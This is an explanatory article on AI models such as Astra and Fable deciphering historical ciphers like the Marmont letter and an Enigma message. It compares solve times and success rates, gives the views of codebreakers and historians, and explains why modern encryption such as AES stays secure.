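Klee had no letter values to start with, but he had far more text, 6,577 digits against Church's 1,300 units. He also had a transcription that someone else had made in 2016. It took about six and a half hours, as long as Astra's entire run on the Marmont letter. Klee describes the search as his own work, and it used a small statistical language model that he trained himself. The case is good evidence for this kind of search, but it doesn't show what a general model like Astra can do when someone simply asks it to solve a cipher.

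### How often the models succeed

People publish solutions more often than failures, so a collection of successes doesn't give a success rate. Daniel Bourdeau lists more than thirty readings, some full and some partial, but the list would be more informative with the number of ciphers he tried. He gave up on at least one, the Marmont letter. Jaff mentions several months of trying other leading models on unsolved ciphers, with no verified solution until Fable's.

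*Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, a study from the HistoCrypt 2026 conference on historical ciphers, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 more systematically. It used encrypted postcards, most of them in simple substitution ciphers, and tested transcription and decipherment separately. The study concluded that GPT-5.2 could do most of the required tasks with acceptable quality.

"Most" implies that the model didn't do some tasks well enough. The demonstrations don't give a success rate either, because they use selected typical postcards.

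The researchers also found that GPT-5.2 can help people with no training in using AI. Church, who knew little about codebreaking, later got similar help from a stronger model. His cipher was also much harder than the kind found on a typical postcard, with 155 signs instead of the 26 or so that simple substitution needs.

### Why the times are hard to compare

Six hours is very short compared with the roughly six months that a French team spent deciphering a 1547 letter from the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V to his ambassador in France. The team's leader, the cryptographer Cécile Pierrot, had expected to need only a few days. The team announced its solution in 2022. Language Log's *Decoding an emperor's letter* quotes a BBC report that the letter has about 70 lines and 120 signs, which makes it similar in size to the Marmont letter.

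These numbers make the ciphers look more alike than they are. According to Pierrot, the letter couldn't be read simply by replacing each sign with a letter of the alphabet. The team also had a different kind of help, a second coded letter that its recipient had translated, while Church had Tant's table from early in the run, if not from the beginning.

William Perwich used a different type of cipher in his letter of 1670. He left the letters of his text unchanged but rearranged them by writing them in a grid and mixing up the columns. Selman reports that the solvers had to find out that there were 20 columns and put them in the right order. They noticed that Q appeared eight times, far too often for English, and that six of the eight were near the right-hand edge, where Perwich had filled up the lines with nulls. Lasry, Biermann and Tomokiyo used their own software and a lot of manual work,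 partly because Perwich had left out a couple of letters. Readers then still had to infer from the history of the period which people and places his numbers stood for.

| Text | Length | Help available | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmont letter | 1,300 units | Values for a third of the units | About six hours of model execution time |
| MVUEH | 82 letters | A nearly identical message | Two days |
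| Urquhart's couplet | 64 numbers | The book that contains the key | 44 minutes |
| Charles V's letter | About 70 lines | A translated letter | About six months |
| Perwich's letter | A grid 20 letters wide | No part of the key | Seven or eight weeks |

The last column doesn't measure the same thing in every row. The figure for Perwich runs from the day the challenge appeared to the day the solutions arrived, though the solvers may have worked on it for only a few evenings. The figures for the models leave out the evenings Church spent checking and the months of Jaff's earlier failed attempts. A text's length also doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to solve. The shortest text in the table took the least time, but MVUEH took eight times as long as the Marmont letter at a small fraction of the length. This is partly because a short message gives the solver less to work with.

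An expert's estimate of how long the same task would have taken by hand is more useful. Weierud thinks a human researcher would have needed weeks or even months to do what Astra did in two days. He can judge this because he spent several weeks on the archive files that the model found. Church similarly estimated weeks for the Marmont letter, but he had never done such work himself.

### Which ciphers suit the models

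Nearly all of these solutions are easy to test. A wrong Enigma setting gives gibberish, and a wrong rule for Urquhart's numbers doesn't produce a rhyming prayer. A model can therefore try many ideas and discard the bad ones without asking anybody. A reader of Schneier on Security quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as writing about the Urquhart solution that AI is "good at things that involve lots of searching and testing".

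Neglect is the other common explanation. Church told AFP that historians "have more important problems to solve", so ciphers like his often go unstudied. This fits the Marmont letter, which hardly anyone had tried to read. It fits less well for MVUEH and Urquhart's couplet, because people had tried to solve both and had missed something. MVUEH had resisted every attempt since 2005, and a British magazine had presented the couplet as an open problem in 1899.

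The pattern also partly reflects how the ciphers were chosen. Jaff told Fable to look for a problem with a clear answer and to avoid the hardest ones, and Astra picked the Enigma message that looked most promising. A model that chooses its own target will tend to look better than one that has to work on whatever an archive contains.

The Marmont letter differs from the other cases mainly in its transcription. Astra had to read the letter's signs from the plate, whereas MVUEH and the Farnese letter already existed as typed text and Urquhart's numbers were in print. Astra had less independence in choosing what to decipher, since Church chose the letter, while Leffer left the choice to the model.

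### What codebreakers and historians think

Weierud, who describes himself as an old cryptanalyst, writes that he is "still in awe" of the Enigma solution and compares Astra's work to that of a professional archive researcher. Tomokiyo calls 2026 a turning point for historical codebreaking but told AFP that he has mixed feelings because AI seems to have solved such difficult problems so easily. A fellow codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." For these hobbyists, being the first to read a letter was much of the reward. Tomokiyo also expects some ciphers to remain unsolved for years because AI has too little related material to use.

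The historical linguist Michelle Waldispühl says in a University of Oslo article that ordinary language models need huge amounts of training text, while a codebreaker may have only half a page, so a person has to stay involved. She worked on a letter from the Thirty Years' War that used up to eight signs for E. In a Hiru News report, she describes that work as a constant back and forth between the machine and a human, and says AI may at some point do it alone.

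The Marmont letter partly answers her objection. Astra didn't have to learn French from the 24 rows of cipher because it could learn the patterns of the language from novels and memoirs. This works less well for a regional dialect or an old form of German with irregular spelling, because there may be few texts to learn from. In those cases, a specialist is still the best judge of whether a reading makes sense.

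Historians with large archives benefit more from being able to read many documents than from solving a single letter. Julie Claustre, who leads the Notre-Dame registers project, told AFP that automatic transcription is "not just a time-saver", because it makes new kinds of research possible. Her registers are not in cipher, but the thousands of coded letters in European archives pose the same problem of volume.

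### Why this does not threaten modern encryption

The Marmont cipher has about 10²¹⁹ possible keys, far more than the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the 128-bit version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data today. The number of possible keys therefore doesn't explain why modern encryption is safer.

The Marmont cipher is weak because a nearly correct key produces nearly correct French. The search program could therefore detect when a change brought the key closer to the right one, and improve it one sign at a time. With AES, a key with 127 of its 128 bits right produces output that looks as random as the output of any other wrong key, so simulated annealing could not improve the key step by step.

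Researchers also use AI to look for mathematical weaknesses in modern systems. Cryptopolitan reports two results from Anthropic. The first is an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, that breaks a small test version in under four hours. It also makes the versions intended for real use easier to break, but the weaker of them would still take about 2¹⁰⁸ operations, or roughly ten trillion years at a trillion operations a second. The second result speeds up an attack on a shortened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. That version has seven rounds of scrambling, while the full 128-bit version has ten.
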